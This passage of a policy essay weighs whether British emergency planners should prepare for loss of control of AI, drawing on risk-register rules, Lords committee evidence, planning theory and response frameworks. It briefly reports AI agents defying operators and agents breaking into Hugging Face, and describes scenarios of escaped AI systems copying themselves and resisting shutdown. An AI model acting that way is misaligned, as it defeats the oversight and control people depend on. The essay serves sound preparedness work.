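Part of the critics' case is about rules, and it would hold even if everyone in government were competent. Suppose officials must estimate the probability of every entry in the risk register over a short period and drop any that fall below a minimum. A danger with no track record could then be left out however serious it was, and its absence would not show that anyone had judged it minor.

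Much of the support for this argument comes from *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), a report by the House of Lords Risk Assessment and Risk Planning Committee. The committee, which sat during the Covid-19 pandemic and took evidence on AI among other dangers, concluded that the government's method was biased against unlikely risks with a high impact. At the time, assessors judged every risk over a two-year period. Roger Hargreaves, who ran the Cabinet Office's emergency planning secretariat, defended this, arguing that assessors become less sure of a risk's direction the further ahead they look. Sir Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, disagreed: "If you take a two-year outlook, you get the wrong answer."

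The Lords returned to the subject in a January 2023 debate, transcribed in Parallel Parliament's *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate* (2023). A committee member listed artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human abilities) among the risks that the government had assessed and planned for inadequately. Lord Rees, an astronomer who had also sat on the committee, said that a two-year horizon was too short when some threats were growing every year, and suggested planning perhaps 20 years ahead.

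Critics who still cite the two-year window are partly out of date. Officials had changed the window before, having used five years in the 2017 register. After the committee reported, the UK Government said it agreed with the spirit of the committee's findings, and assessors now use five years for everything except malicious threats.

The longer window matters for a risk that is growing. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of losing control of an AI system were 0.05% this year and doubled annually. Over two years it would come to about 0.15%, which gets the lowest likelihood score. Over five it would be about 1.5%, which scores 3 out of 5. The sixth year alone would carry slightly more risk than the first five together, but it would fall outside the assessment. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, told the committee that assessors should examine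 a risk's "velocity", or how fast it can go from unlikely to likely. The longer window partly accounts for this, provided officials do not class loss of control with malicious threats.

Some versions of the argument include the claim that officials exclude any risk with less than a 1-in-100,000 chance. Neither the committee's description of the scoring nor the UK Government guide to the current method includes such a threshold, and the lowest band in the guide covers anything below 0.2%. A threshold would make little difference anyway. To exclude loss of control on those grounds, an official would have to be extraordinarily confident that it won't happen, and the disagreement among experts gives little basis for that confidence. The current method does have a vaguer limit, because departments leave "highly unlikely extremes" out of their worst-case scenarios without giving a number for "highly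 unlikely". A cautious department could therefore write a very mild scenario for AI.

The demand for a probability is a better target for criticism than the horizon or the supposed floor. The Lords committee found that the uncertainty in a likelihood estimate can span at least a factor of ten, which on the present scale often covers two or three of the five bands. For loss of control it may well be wider. Ortwin Renn, a German risk researcher, told the committee about a system that sorts risks by how a government should manage them, using features such as uncertainty, persistence and reversibility as well as likelihood. Germany, the Netherlands and Switzerland use versions of it to try to rely less on a single number. Loss of control would fit Renn's "Pandora's box" class, for risks whose likelihood and impact are both uncertain and whose damage would be wide-ranging, persistent and irreversible.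 Another witness, Kristen MacAskill, suggested replacing probability with capability, so that officials would ask how well the country could cope with each event. The country would presumably cope badly with a loss of control over AI, so officials would find it hard to leave that risk off the list.

But the British rules do not keep out every new danger. The 2026 register's pandemic scenario covers "disease X", a pathogen nobody has identified yet. Assessors can still estimate its likelihood, partly because they can count earlier pandemics. Several other changes in that edition followed real events. Officials added cyberattacks on water systems after reports of such attacks, and revised the national power cut scenario after the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal. A danger seems much easier to get onto the register once something like it has happened. But a precedent isn't strictly required,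 because the register also includes a nuclear miscalculation between other countries, and there have been only near misses of that kind.

So officials could have included loss of control. The critics are right that we can infer little about its importance from its absence, particularly as the Cabinet Office has never aimed to list every risk. But they would be wrong to say that the rules made the omission inevitable.

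An entry in the register would not have guaranteed good planning either. In 2017 officials listed emerging infectious diseases, a category that included new coronaviruses, and estimated that an outbreak might kill up to 100 people. By mid-November 2021 Covid-19 was the recorded cause of 166,730 British deaths. Planners had concentrated on pandemic influenza, which they expected to kill as many as 750,000 people. Sir Oliver Letwin, a former minister, called their attention to it "monomaniacal". A department that had to write a scenario for AI might make the same mistake by preparing for a minor incident, such as a rogue chatbot embarrassing a bank.

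The Lords committee wanted the government to move away from forecasting separate risks and build a general ability to cope with shocks, rather than lengthen its list of risks. Critics who cite the committee's account of the problem to support a dedicated plan for AI should admit that it recommended a different solution.

### Whether "imagination" is the right word

The critics' main difficulty is that British officials had clearly imagined losing control of AI, since they had written scenarios for it and paid for a study of it. In February 2026 an MP asked what mechanisms coordinated preparedness for loss of control across government. Narayan replied the following month that many experts took the possibility seriously, and pointed to research at the AI Security Institute. The reply was mostly about research rather than preparedness, but it shows that the department knew about the problem.

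Critics can answer that the Commission's charge was about failing to plan for a known danger. The aviation analysts had heard of suicide hijackings too, but the commissioners wanted somebody to flesh out the scenarios, test them and turn them into action. Britain has a recent example of the same failure. In 2016 officials ran Exercise Cygnus, which simulated an influenza pandemic, and concluded that the country's plans could not cope with a severe one. Another exercise that year, Alice, covered a large coronavirus outbreak, and participants raised questions about quarantine and protective equipment that came up again in 2020. The Lords committee found that the government had not carried out the central lessons of Cygnus before Covid-19 arrived, and that criticism of the response could not fairly be dismissed as hindsight.

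The neglect of Cygnus's lessons was not really a failure of imagination. Karen Reddin, a lecturer in disaster management who took part in the exercise, blamed a "lack of will" to act on them while the EU referendum and Brexit competed for attention. The participants had spent days imagining a pandemic, but afterwards they lacked time, money and a minister who cared. The Commission would have called these failures of policy, capabilities or management. If every neglected plan counts as a failure of imagination, the charge can never be wrong and the Commission's other three categories are redundant.

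The phrase "failure of imagination" holds up better in a narrower sense. People can know that something might happen without grasping how big it would be or how soon it could come. The commissioners thought Presidents Clinton and Bush both understood that bin Laden was dangerous but not how many people he might kill. They pointed out that even Clarke, when he asked the national security adviser a week before the attacks to picture a day on which terrorists had killed Americans, wrote of hundreds of deaths rather than thousands.

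Whether British officials were in the same position depends on what they did with their scenarios. They might have estimated the damage, traced the response hour by hour until somebody lacked the power to act, and then advised ministers that floods deserved the money more. In that case the critics could dispute their priorities but could not fairly accuse them of a lack of imagination. Or the scenario might be just a heading and a paragraph in the science department's register that nobody had read since it was written. Jarvis's answer to Parliament is consistent with either possibility. But officials were still working out a response to agent incidents in October 2026, which suggests that they had not worked very far through the scenario.

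The charge of failed imagination is strongest where British planners sorted AI into categories they already had, as an aid to attackers and as a chronic risk. Neither category calls for a plan to stop a system that is itself the problem. Similarly, before September 2001 American air defenders considered hijacked planes, but only those coming from overseas, because that was where they expected threats to come from. The 9/11 Commission observed that agencies sometimes fit their mission to their abilities by "defining away the hardest part of their job". Classifying AI as a chronic risk looks like an example, even if no one intended it that way.

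A lack of imagination probably doesn't explain the rest of the gap, so more scenarios and workshops probably wouldn't close it. Britain already has a fair number of both. If the failure was one of policy and management, a minister has to decide whether the country should have a plan for loss of control and, if so, assign a named official to write it.

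## The case that the omission is sensible prioritization

A minister could defend a decision not to make a dedicated plan for loss of control without claiming that the danger is imaginary. Security specialists, legal scholars and political scientists worked out most of the arguments years ago, in disputes about terrorism, nuclear power and drinking water. The arguments start from the fact that planners have far too little money and staff to prepare for every possible disaster.

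### Imaginable disasters have no limit

The American security specialist Bruce Schneier, in *Terrorists Don't Do Movie Plots* (2005), complained that officials were preparing for scenes from action films, such as terrorists spreading anthrax from crop dusters. In *New Internationalist*, he defined a movie-plot threat as "an overly specific attack scenario". Such plots are possible, but defending against one works only if the government guesses right. If it spends billions protecting underground trains and terrorists bomb a bus instead, perhaps because the trains are protected, it has wasted the money.

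Schneier also rejects the 9/11 Commission's diagnosis of a failure of imagination, which critics borrow. In a column that Boing Boing (2009) excerpted, he mocked the practice of asking science fiction writers to invent terrorist plots. He blamed the September 11 attacks on poor coordination and local control within the FBI, along with some luck for the attackers. He thought more imagination would mostly make people overestimate the risk.

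Schneier (2010) argues more broadly, in *Worst-Case Thinking Makes Us Nuts, Not Safe*, that worst-case thinking can support any decision or its opposite. His example is flights near Icelandic volcanic ash. Planes that fly may crash, but grounding them may mean that organs reach transplant patients too late. An AI emergency would present the same difficulty. An official who imagines the worst an escaped system could do will want to shut down the data centres it runs on, while one who imagines hospitals without computers will want to keep the centres running.

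Vivid scenarios also distort people's judgment of risk. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein's *Probability Neglect* (2002) describes a tendency to focus on how bad an outcome would be and give too little weight to how likely it is, especially when the outcome arouses strong emotion. In one study he cites, people were asked what they would pay to avoid taking part in an imagined experiment. For those facing a possible $20 penalty, the median offer was $1 when the chance was 1% and $18 when it was 99%. For those facing a short, painful but harmless electric shock, it was $7 at 1% and only $10 at 99%.

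Sunstein's own experiment gave a weaker result. He asked 83 law students what they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. When the risk was ten times as high, students who read a plain description offered 173% more on average, and those who read a gruesome one offered 81% more. He had predicted this pattern, but the difference between the two increases was not statistically significant.

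Defenders can reasonably say that human extinction caused by machines is about as gruesome as a scenario gets, so planners should be suspicious of their own sense of urgency and the public's. Sunstein wanted specialists with some independence from elected politicians to check whether a feared risk was real, which is roughly the purpose of the expert panels behind the British register.

In a later essay, *‘We simply do not know’*, Sunstein considers a government that always tries to eliminate the worst case. Suppose it faces 20 hazards that could each be catastrophic but have unknown probabilities, and 20 lesser hazards, some with a 90% chance of happening. If it pays whatever it takes to remove the catastrophic hazards, it may have no money left for the near-certain ones. Sunstein also notes that scholars used to offer nuclear power and genetically modified crops as good candidates for this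 approach, and that both examples now look badly out of date.

This is a powerful argument against listing a danger merely because it is frightening, but there may be other reasons to include loss of control. Sunstein discusses the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, who would apply worst-case reasoning only to credible threats, and loss of control passes that test more easily than an alien invasion does. AI agents have already acted against their operators' instructions, and a British department thought the larger danger credible enough to write scenarios for it. A planner could also ask whether existing plans would leave something important undone. If generators and shelters would deal with most of a catastrophe's effects, it hardly needs its own plan. People would still argue about borderline cases, but these two tests would keep the list finite.

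Schneier's objection also applies better to specific plots than to whole categories of emergency. A plan for what to do if one company's model escapes and crashes the stock market on a Friday afternoon would address a movie plot. A team that can trace and isolate a misbehaving AI agent does not have to guess which company's agent it will be, or why it misbehaved. *Movie-Plot Threats* (2005), which Schneier wrote after Hurricane Katrina, recommended spending more on emergency response because such spending reduces the suffering from any disaster, including those that nobody predicted.

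Neglect of probability can also work in the other direction, and Sunstein found that people often round small risks down to zero. In one study, 90% of people said they would not wear a seat belt after hearing that the chance of dying in an accident was 0.00000025 per trip. Over 55 years of two trips a day, that adds up to about a 1% chance of death. Governments have less excuse for rounding down because they are responsible for whole populations. A one-in-500,000 risk of death is hardly worth one person's attention, but if 200 million people face it, about 400 of them will die. An official who dismisses loss of control because it is "unlikely," without asking how unlikely, is also neglecting probability.

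Sunstein ends up closer to the critics than defenders might expect. He thinks strong precautions are reasonable, provided they don't cost too much, when the probability of a real catastrophe is unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent. He includes AI among his examples. His warnings about bankruptcy concern expensive measures such as banning a technology, and a contingency plan would cost far less.

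### When resilience beats anticipation

In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky offered a theory of what governments should do with the money they save by not planning for every scenario. He contrasted anticipation, which means predicting a harm and preventing it, with resilience, which means coping with harm once it appears, learning from it and recovering, preferably in better shape than before.

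*Risk and Safety*, by Wildavsky and Wildavsky, explains that a government relying on anticipation has to know what will happen, how probable it is, and how to prevent it without making things worse. Resilience depends on general resources, such as wealth, knowledge, communications and capable organisations, which people can use on problems they did not foresee. A government that spends those resources on a wrong prediction has fewer left to deal with events it did not predict.

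According to *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* (Short, 1990), a review of the book, Wildavsky accepted anticipation when officials could predict the change well and knew what to do about it. If only one of these was true, he still leaned towards resilience. Loss of control currently falls well short of both conditions, because experts disagree about how likely it is and nobody has much practice at containing a system that adapts to attempts to contain it.

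The UK Government defends its all-hazards planning on similar grounds, saying in its guide to the 2026 register that it cannot perfectly predict how risks will unfold. Much of the guide's advice fits Wildavsky's argument. The guide encourages businesses to keep backup generators working, check what their suppliers depend on and plan for long staff absences. A hospital supplier that did all this would be better prepared for an AI emergency that no official had described.

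But British officials only partly agree with him. In the same guide, they recommend preparing for specific scenarios as well as common consequences. The register has separate entries for flooding from the sea, from rivers and from surface water, although all three flood homes and cut off electricity. Officials evidently believe that the cause of a flood changes the response enough to justify a separate assessment. Anyone who cites the guide as a reason to leave out AI has to explain why the same reasoning doesn't apply to an AI system that is still spreading.

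There is a more basic problem with applying Wildavsky's theory to loss of control. He wanted societies to accept small dangers because the resulting mistakes teach people how to avoid large ones. This works when people can recover from the mistakes. The 2026 definition of loss of control covers only cases in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, so people might be unable to recover and use what they learned.

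Wildavsky's own writing leaves room for such an exception. In *Trial Without Error* (1979), a letter he wrote days after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, he called the evils that might occur "endless" compared with those that had. He proposed covering only "the most likely or most dangerous" and dealing with the others as they arose. He also conceded that a society that left everything to resilience would overload its capacity to respond. Loss of control may not be among the most likely dangers, but there is a good case that it is among the most dangerous, so a follower of Wildavsky could plan for it without giving up his theory.

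Some of his followers draw a different conclusion. A piece from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank, applies *Searching for Safety* to AI and concludes that people can only discover how to make AI safe by developing it. It argues that a system can be resilient only if parts of it face risks, and therefore calls open-source AI a cornerstone of any safety strategy. This argument has merit for small failures, such as an agent deleting a database, because the harm is bearable and the developer and everyone else who hears about it can learn from it.

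The argument is weaker when many parts can fail together. Short observed that backups protect a system only if one part's failure doesn't bring down its backups, and that in large, closely connected systems it often does. Two hospitals with separate emergency plans may rent their computing from the same cloud company. Copies of an escaped model would probably share whatever weakness or tendency led to the first escape. If the model is openly available, its developer can't withdraw the copies that other people hold.

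Short also gave governments more credit than Wildavsky did for anticipating hazards. Public health improved partly because officials monitored disease and found hazards early enough to prevent some of the damage. Monitoring AI incidents would similarly help officials prevent harms and recover from them, since both require early information.

### Plans for events nobody understands

If a government does order a plan for loss of control, the plan may be worthless. In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke used the term "fantasy documents" for detailed plans that organisations write for disasters they know too little about to manage, such as a huge oil spill or a nuclear war. The planners may be sincere, but they often compare the unfamiliar disaster to one they know how to handle, which makes the plan look sound. Oil companies had official plans for cleaning up a large spill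 off Alaska before the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground there in 1989, but they did not have enough equipment ready to carry them out.

This could happen with AI. A department with three months to produce a loss-of-control plan might take its cyberattack plan, replace the hacker with an AI system, and assume that the developer can always switch the system off. Ministers would then feel safer than they did without a plan, and be less inclined to pay for anything better.

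Britain's influenza plan is a recent example of an expensive failure, although Clarke's label fits it only partly. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry examined the plan in its first report (Module 1), published in July 2024. Officials had ranked the danger correctly. Pandemic influenza had been among the gravest risks on the national register since the first edition in 2008, and in 2011 the health departments published a strategy for it. They assumed a new influenza virus would spread so fast that trying to stop it would waste effort, so they planned to treat the sick, hand out stockpiled antiviral drugs, vaccinate people once a vaccine existed, and keep daily life as normal as possible.

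A coronavirus caused the 2020 pandemic. The stockpiled influenza drugs did not work against it, and infected people could pass it on before they felt ill. Ministers soon decided to suppress the virus through lockdowns and mass testing and tracing, for which officials had made little preparation. The inquiry concluded that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic, and that the government had all but abandoned its only pandemic strategy when the coronavirus arrived.

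Defenders of leaving AI off the list can cite this failure as evidence. Influenza pandemics had happened several times in the previous century, scientists understood the virus well, and a whole department took the threat seriously, but the plan still didn't fit what happened. Officials know far less about how people might lose control of an AI system, so a plan written today would probably fit even worse.

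But the inquiry wanted officials to consider a wider range of scenarios, and did not tell the government to write fewer plans. It criticised them for relying on a single worst-case scenario, and for preparing to cope with a pandemic's effects rather than to limit its spread. In its July 2025 progress report, the UK Government promised to review how assessors could give more prominence to variations on each risk. It had also started work with the Royal Academy of Engineering on a pilot that begins with the country's capabilities and assesses how well they would serve in a broader range of emergencies.

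Health officials also changed how they plan for pandemics. They were writing a response plan for respiratory diseases in general, and intended to adapt it later for infections that spread by other routes. They no longer have to guess which virus they will face, because the plan is organised by route of transmission. AI planners could similarly start from how a system might copy itself or obtain computing power, without assuming why it escaped.

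Some of the influenza planning also helped with COVID-19. After Exercise Cygnus in 2016, officials drafted an emergency powers bill for an influenza pandemic, and they later used it as the basis for the Coronavirus Act 2020. They could reuse the draft because it depended less on the biology of the virus than the drug stockpile did. Similarly, an AI plan that settled who may order a company to shut down a system would probably still be useful if planners had guessed wrong about the system.

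South Korea's experience complicates the choice between anticipation and resilience. After an outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus disease, in 2015, it changed its laws and prepared to approve and expand testing quickly. When Covid-19 arrived, it could test and trace much earlier than Britain. South Koreans had learned from a harm that had already happened, as Wildavsky recommended, but they used the lesson to prepare for a particular kind of threat. The AI incidents of summer 2026 gave British officials an opportunity to do the same after much less harm.

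Clarke's warning remains a good reason to test any plan on people who are free to say that it won't work. The British government's progress report describes a pilot of red teaming, in which outsiders look for flaws in official plans, and a permanent capability due by autumn 2026. A plan for AI would need this testing more than most, because so few officials have the experience to tell whether it would work.

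### Policies that do not depend on a forecast

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the most direct case against building AI policy around loss of control in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades as people and organisations slowly adapted. They doubt that anyone can reliably estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe, so they warn that policies that make sense only if superintelligence is near could do a lot of harm if it isn't. Their main example is nonproliferation, which means restricting who may build or possess powerful models. They argue that this would concentrate AI in a few companies, whose failures would then affect everyone, and leave fewer people able to develop defences.

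Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience because people with very different forecasts can support it. Their proposals include incident reporting, whistleblower protection, and helping defenders such as software developers use AI themselves. They also think engineers have many ordinary ways to control AI systems, such as limiting a system's permissions and adding circuit breakers that halt it when something goes wrong. Narayan concluded that existing security measures and monitoring would almost certainly have prevented the incidents of summer 2026, which gives this view some support.

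If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI will change society slowly, governments have time to prepare. The two still recommend resilience, by which they mean acting now so that people can deal better with whatever goes wrong later.

This makes it awkward for a government to cite them in defence of its record. They proposed incident reporting in 2025, and in October 2026 British officials were still examining how it should work. A government that has been slow to build resilience can't easily say that it chose resilience over speculative scenarios.

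The RAND researcher Brian Jackson supports a similar shift of attention in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026). He thinks too much strategic work has focused on the extremes of human extinction and radical abundance. There are many futures between these extremes in which AI systems regularly cause accidents costing from millions to billions of dollars. Jackson takes the idea from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that some accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complicated ways and leave little time to correct mistakes. Companies are now adding AI agents to systems that already fit this description. In a 2026 Deloitte survey that Jackson cites, only one in five firms already using AI had a mature way of governing autonomous agents.

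Jackson's figures weaken Narayan's reassurance. Ordinary safeguards might well prevent most incidents, but only if they are in place, and most firms in the survey did not think their own arrangements were mature. Narayan's argument also gives planners a reason to do more about AI emergencies, since frequent, moderate accidents are what emergency services deal with. Preparing for them would help with some less severe losses of control too, because responders would already know whom to call and how to keep services running.

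Narayanan and Kapoor object most strongly to policies that impose burdens whether or not the forecast is right, such as restrictions on open models, which affect developers from the first day. A contingency plan has most of its effect only if the emergency happens, and someone who thinks the emergency very unlikely can still agree to a short plan while refusing to fund a long one. The forecast therefore matters more to how much planning governments should do than to whether they should do any. Their approach may fall short when ordinary safeguards have failed to hold a system. Stronger hospitals and more competition among developers would limit the damage, but somebody would still have to find the system and stop it.

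### Who takes charge

A government that accepted the defenders' case against a detailed plan would still have to decide who would lead the response. Clarke's earlier research shows the confusion that can follow when nobody has decided this. In 1981 an electrical fault started a fire in a state office building in Binghamton, New York, and spread toxic soot through the building and into the streets. Short recounts that the building was fairly new and the authorities had access to up-to-date science. More than 20 organisations became involved, including health agencies, unions, hospitals and private firms, and they struggled to establish who was responsible for what. Three agencies ended up responsible for the building and the people exposed, but only after long negotiations, and formal risk assessment played little part until then.

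Binghamton had plenty of the general resources that Wildavsky valued, but the organisations involved had no agreement about who had authority. They had to negotiate one while people waited to hear whether they had been poisoned. There would be much less time to negotiate if an AI system were copying itself.

The British government decides in advance who will lead the response to the risks it ranks highest. According to its July 2025 progress report, the Cabinet Office had written an internal operational plan for each catastrophic risk, with rough thresholds for when it would take over the response. In a national power cut, for example, the energy department would work with the grid operator to restore electricity while the Cabinet Office coordinated everyone else. So although the government emphasizes preparing for emergencies of any kind, it still assigns roles according to the cause.

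The public record on AI is closer to Binghamton. The science department, the National Cyber Security Centre, the AI Security Institute, the Cabinet Office and the Prime Minister's new committee all have a part in the work, and any could plausibly lead it. Ministers could choose a lead without first agreeing on how likely loss of control is.

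## The case for preparing general capabilities, and whether a useful plan is possible

Some researchers accept that nobody can predict which AI disaster will come, but they don't think this excuses governments from planning. They think governments could do much more of their planning without a forecast, by working out what they would have to do in many different disasters and making sure they could do it.

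### Planning without a forecast

This approach comes from a field called decision making under deep uncertainty. Uncertainty is deep when experts cannot agree on the probabilities of events, or on a model for estimating them. The chance of losing control of an AI system is deeply uncertain in this sense, because anyone estimating it lacks both the long records and the fair idea of causes that an insurer has when pricing fire insurance.

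The textbook way to choose between options is to multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. If the probabilities are guesses, slightly different guesses may reverse the ranking of the options. Planners who face deep uncertainty instead test each option against a wide range of futures and look for options that do tolerably well in most of them. American regulators did something like this in 2009, when they asked whether each large bank could survive a recession worse than the one they expected. Dutch flood planners favour defences that they can extend if the water rises faster than expected. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) cites both fields as precedents and argues that no government has seriously applied the method to AI.

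The method favours no-regret measures, which are worth having in many futures, including those where the feared event never happens. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*, Hugging Face then advised others to keep an AI model on their own computers for investigating incidents, so that they would not have to send sensitive evidence to an outside service. This is an example of a no-regret measure because a firm could also use the model to investigate an attack by a human hacker.

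RAND researchers have made similar recommendations for governments. *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus* (Hodgson, Horton and Malone, 2025) recommends more war games, more AI expertise in government and stronger critical infrastructure. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States concentrate on avoiding strategic disaster whatever course AI takes, and on keeping its options open. Few people would object to this advice, but it is too general to be much help to a resilience team with a small budget that has to decide what to buy first.

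### How the 2026 pilot worked

Mengesha and colleagues tried to produce an order of priority. They started by collecting scenarios in four classes: loss of control, concentration of power, biological attacks that use AI, and cyberattacks that use AI. For each class, they chose three yes-or-no questions and looked for a scenario to fit each of the eight combinations of answers. For loss of control, the questions were whether access to the AI capability is concentrated in a few hands, whether the harm is tangible, and whether AI has begun to improve itself. If several scenarios fitted a combination, they took the most severe one. This would make 32 scenarios across the four classes, but the paper gives the total as 28 in one place and 29 in another.

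The questions were meant to stop the team from simply collecting the scenarios it found most interesting. American officials once derived a national list of emergency capabilities from 15 planning scenarios, 12 of which involved terrorism, so the list was skewed toward terrorism.

Next, the team listed 65 capabilities, each a function applied to a target. For example, containing compute applies the function "contain" to the target "compute", meaning the computers that run AI systems. This wording is clumsy but useful, because an auditor could check whether a country's officials can cut a system off from the computers it runs on, while being "ready for rogue AI" is too vague for anyone to check.

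Raters then took one capability and one scenario at a time and asked three questions, which the team calls gates:

- Applicable: does the scenario create a need for this capability?
- Deployable: could a competent government improvise it in time, with no specific preparation?
- Necessary: would the response fail without it because nothing else could take its place?

They also scored effectiveness and side effects from 1 to 3. A 3 for effectiveness means the capability would change the course of the crisis. A 1 for side effects means the only downside is the money and effort spent, and a 3 means the harm would last for years or fall on people who were in little danger to begin with. Separate scores matter because a combined score could make a powerful but destructive measure look the same as a harmless one that barely works.

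The scores also depend on when the government acts. Raters judged each measure's effectiveness at the first point in the scenario where it was needed, a well-meaning government would know and agree that it should act, and the measure could still reach its target. Real governments often act later, so the scores are probably somewhat too high.

Finally, the team turned the ratings into priorities by applying five decision rules, each representing a strategy a government might prefer. A capability's score under a rule is the share of scenarios in which it meets that rule's conditions.

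| Decision rule | When a capability counts |
|---|---|
| No-regret | It applies, is at least partly effective and has no severe side effects |
| Decisive only | It would change the course of the crisis and has no severe side effects |
| Do no harm | It is at least partly effective and costs only money and effort |
| Load-bearing | It is at least partly effective and has no substitute |
| Worst case | As for load-bearing, but only in scenarios that threaten human existence |

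"No-regret" has a narrower meaning here than usual. Every scenario in the collection is a crisis, so a high score means a capability would help in many kinds of crisis. It doesn't show that the capability would be worth its cost if no crisis came, and the ratings don't include costs.

### What the pilot found

The results are preliminary, and Mengesha and colleagues say they treat the specific ranking as tentative. They had time to rate only 13 of the 65 capabilities, did the rating themselves, and rated each one at most twice.

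Two forms of coordination, mobilizing government institutions and acting jointly with other countries, ranked at or near the top under almost every rule. If a larger panel of experts reached the same result, governments could start on coordination before agreeing on how likely an AI crisis is or how much risk to accept.

The exception was the decisive-only rule, under which mobilising institutions scored 0.04, or about one scenario in 28. Containing an AI system where it is deployed scored highest, at 0.32, or about nine of the 28. Coordination helps in almost every scenario but is rarely decisive by itself. A government could follow the pilot's most robust advice, coordinate well, and still have no way to stop the system.

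The team also found that all but one of the 13 capabilities would generally need preparation before the crisis. The gap between what the scenarios required and what a government could improvise was 62% for loss of control and 57% for concentration of power, but only 38% for biological attacks and 36% for cyberattacks. The difference seems plausible, since countries already have public health laboratories and cyber response teams. It is also some evidence against relying on all-hazards planning alone, though the raters were guessing about things no state has ever done.

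Some loss-of-control scenarios needed 12 of the 13 capabilities at once, with no substitute for any of them, which is the most awkward result for advocates of planning. Mengesha and colleagues conclude that a government with only some of these capabilities "may effectively hold nothing". As an illustration, if a response had 12 indispensable parts, each with an independent 90% chance of working, the chance that all 12 would work is 0.9¹², or about 28%. Perfecting one part would raise that chance only to 31%.

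The same study that shows why governments should prepare also suggests that modest preparation could achieve very little. A sceptical official could reasonably say that a country should either pay for all the preparations or spend the money on flood defences.

That conclusion is too strong. Twelve was the maximum, and the scenarios within a class differed about as much as the classes did from one another, so a government would probably need to do less in some losses of control. The raters also had to judge each capability as either necessary or not. They counted it as necessary if other indispensable measures depended on it, so every step in a long chain would count as indispensable. Real responses often fail only partly. A team that finds and removes half the copies of an escaped system has not solved the problem, but it may have given a hospital time to move its patients. Coordination with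 cloud companies would also help in a cyberattack, so the money spent on it would not be wasted even if the other capabilities were never developed.

A bigger problem for the argument about priorities is that the collection contains only AI crises. Mengesha and colleagues compare AI capabilities with one another across these crises, so their method as it stands can't show whether any of them should get money that would otherwise go to a different kind of emergency, such as floods. The method also still relies partly on prediction. Counting 28 scenarios equally has the same effect on the ranking as giving each one a weight of 1/28, and someone who thinks half of them are absurd would get different results. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of scenarios acts as a hidden weighting.

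They checked their collection of scenarios against five possible worlds for 2030 described by the British government's science office. Every scenario could happen in at least two of the five. But only about 14% fitted the world called Slow Burn, so an official who expects slow progress in AI has much less reason to buy these capabilities soon.

Britain could do this work properly through its existing National Capabilities Assessment. In 2026 the government used it to assess 23 response capabilities, and for the first time had a red team look for flaws. Adding a set of AI scenarios would be a fairly small change, and would allow AI to be considered alongside other emergencies, which the pilot did not do.

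### What a loss-of-control plan would contain

A list of capabilities doesn't specify how people would use them. Proposals for loss-of-control plans mostly follow the sequence that computer security teams use: detect the incident, confirm it, contain it, remove the cause and recover.

Somani and colleagues say the most about the early steps. They want developers and researchers to agree on standard tests for dangerous capabilities, companies to rehearse their escalation procedures regularly, and governments to consider making companies report AI risks and incidents. They consider firewalls, malware detection and other ordinary defences essential but possibly not enough. They also recommend better security for model weights, to make it harder for anyone, including the model, to copy them.

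Gruetzemacher leaves detection and confirmation out of his framework. He suggests that catastrophic incidents may be easier to recognise than small ones, and that a response should still work when detection is poor. This is the least convincing part of his proposal, because by the time an incident is catastrophic enough for anyone to recognise, it will probably be much harder to contain.

His advice on what to do next is more useful. If interacting AI systems have spiralled out of control by accident, he recommends circuit-breakers, which automatically cut the connections between them and are easy to reset. Stock exchanges similarly halt trading during a crash, and nuclear reactors shut down automatically when a reading leaves the safe range. A circuit-breaker should disconnect the system if the breaker fails. Governments and companies could install many circuit-breakers now with little political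 difficulty, and Narayanan and Kapoor also favour them.

If a system is actively resisting control, Gruetzemacher recommends a series of increasingly severe steps, each of which stays in place until responders have confirmed that the threat is gone. He groups the steps into three classes:

| Class | What responders would do | Who would have to approve it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Watch the system more closely, isolate it, disrupt no more than one data centre | Often the developer alone |
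| 1 | Restrict networks or shut down groups of data centres | National authorities |
| 2 | Shut down critical infrastructure across wide areas | The highest political level |

The middle entry in the last column is an inference from Gruetzemacher's general principle that more damaging steps need more senior approval. He proposes that responders move up a class when the incident has done about as much damage as the next class of measures would cause. This is a sensible way to keep the response in proportion, but it needs some adjustment for a system that is still spreading. Responders who waited for the damage to reach the threshold would act too late, so they would have to estimate future damage when they knew least. Class 2 measures could cut off food, water and medical care for billions of people, so he wants very strong confirmation first, though he admits that responders may be unable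 to get it quickly.

Even after containing the system, responders would have to remove it before restoring the networks, or it could start again. That might make a shutdown last much longer than ministers expected, so Gruetzemacher wants countries to strengthen their food supplies, medical supplies and power systems as part of AI planning. Leaders are more likely to order a necessary shutdown if they know the country can survive it. Ordinary resilience spending therefore has an additional use, and a flood planner and an AI planner could easily support buying the same generators.

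The proposals cover international cooperation in much less detail. Gruetzemacher lists its absence as one of the main limitations of his framework, because no country could manage a widely spread system without getting help from other countries or interfering in their territory. According to Gruetzemacher's summary, an October 2025 RAND outline by Boudreaux and colleagues concentrates on the institutions a country would need. None of this is yet a plan ready for officials to follow.

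### What happened when people tried to respond

The Robot Insurgency exercises that Smith and colleagues ran in 2025 give some idea of where officials would struggle. Each lasted two hours and had 11 to 14 players. Current or former government officials filled 17 of the 50 places, and analysts from RAND and other organisations filled the rest. The groups ranged from one with a single official among 12 players to one made up entirely of officials.

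The players first heard that a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, had spread through computer systems around the world and were taking over factories. The agents would not communicate, and nobody knew their goals.

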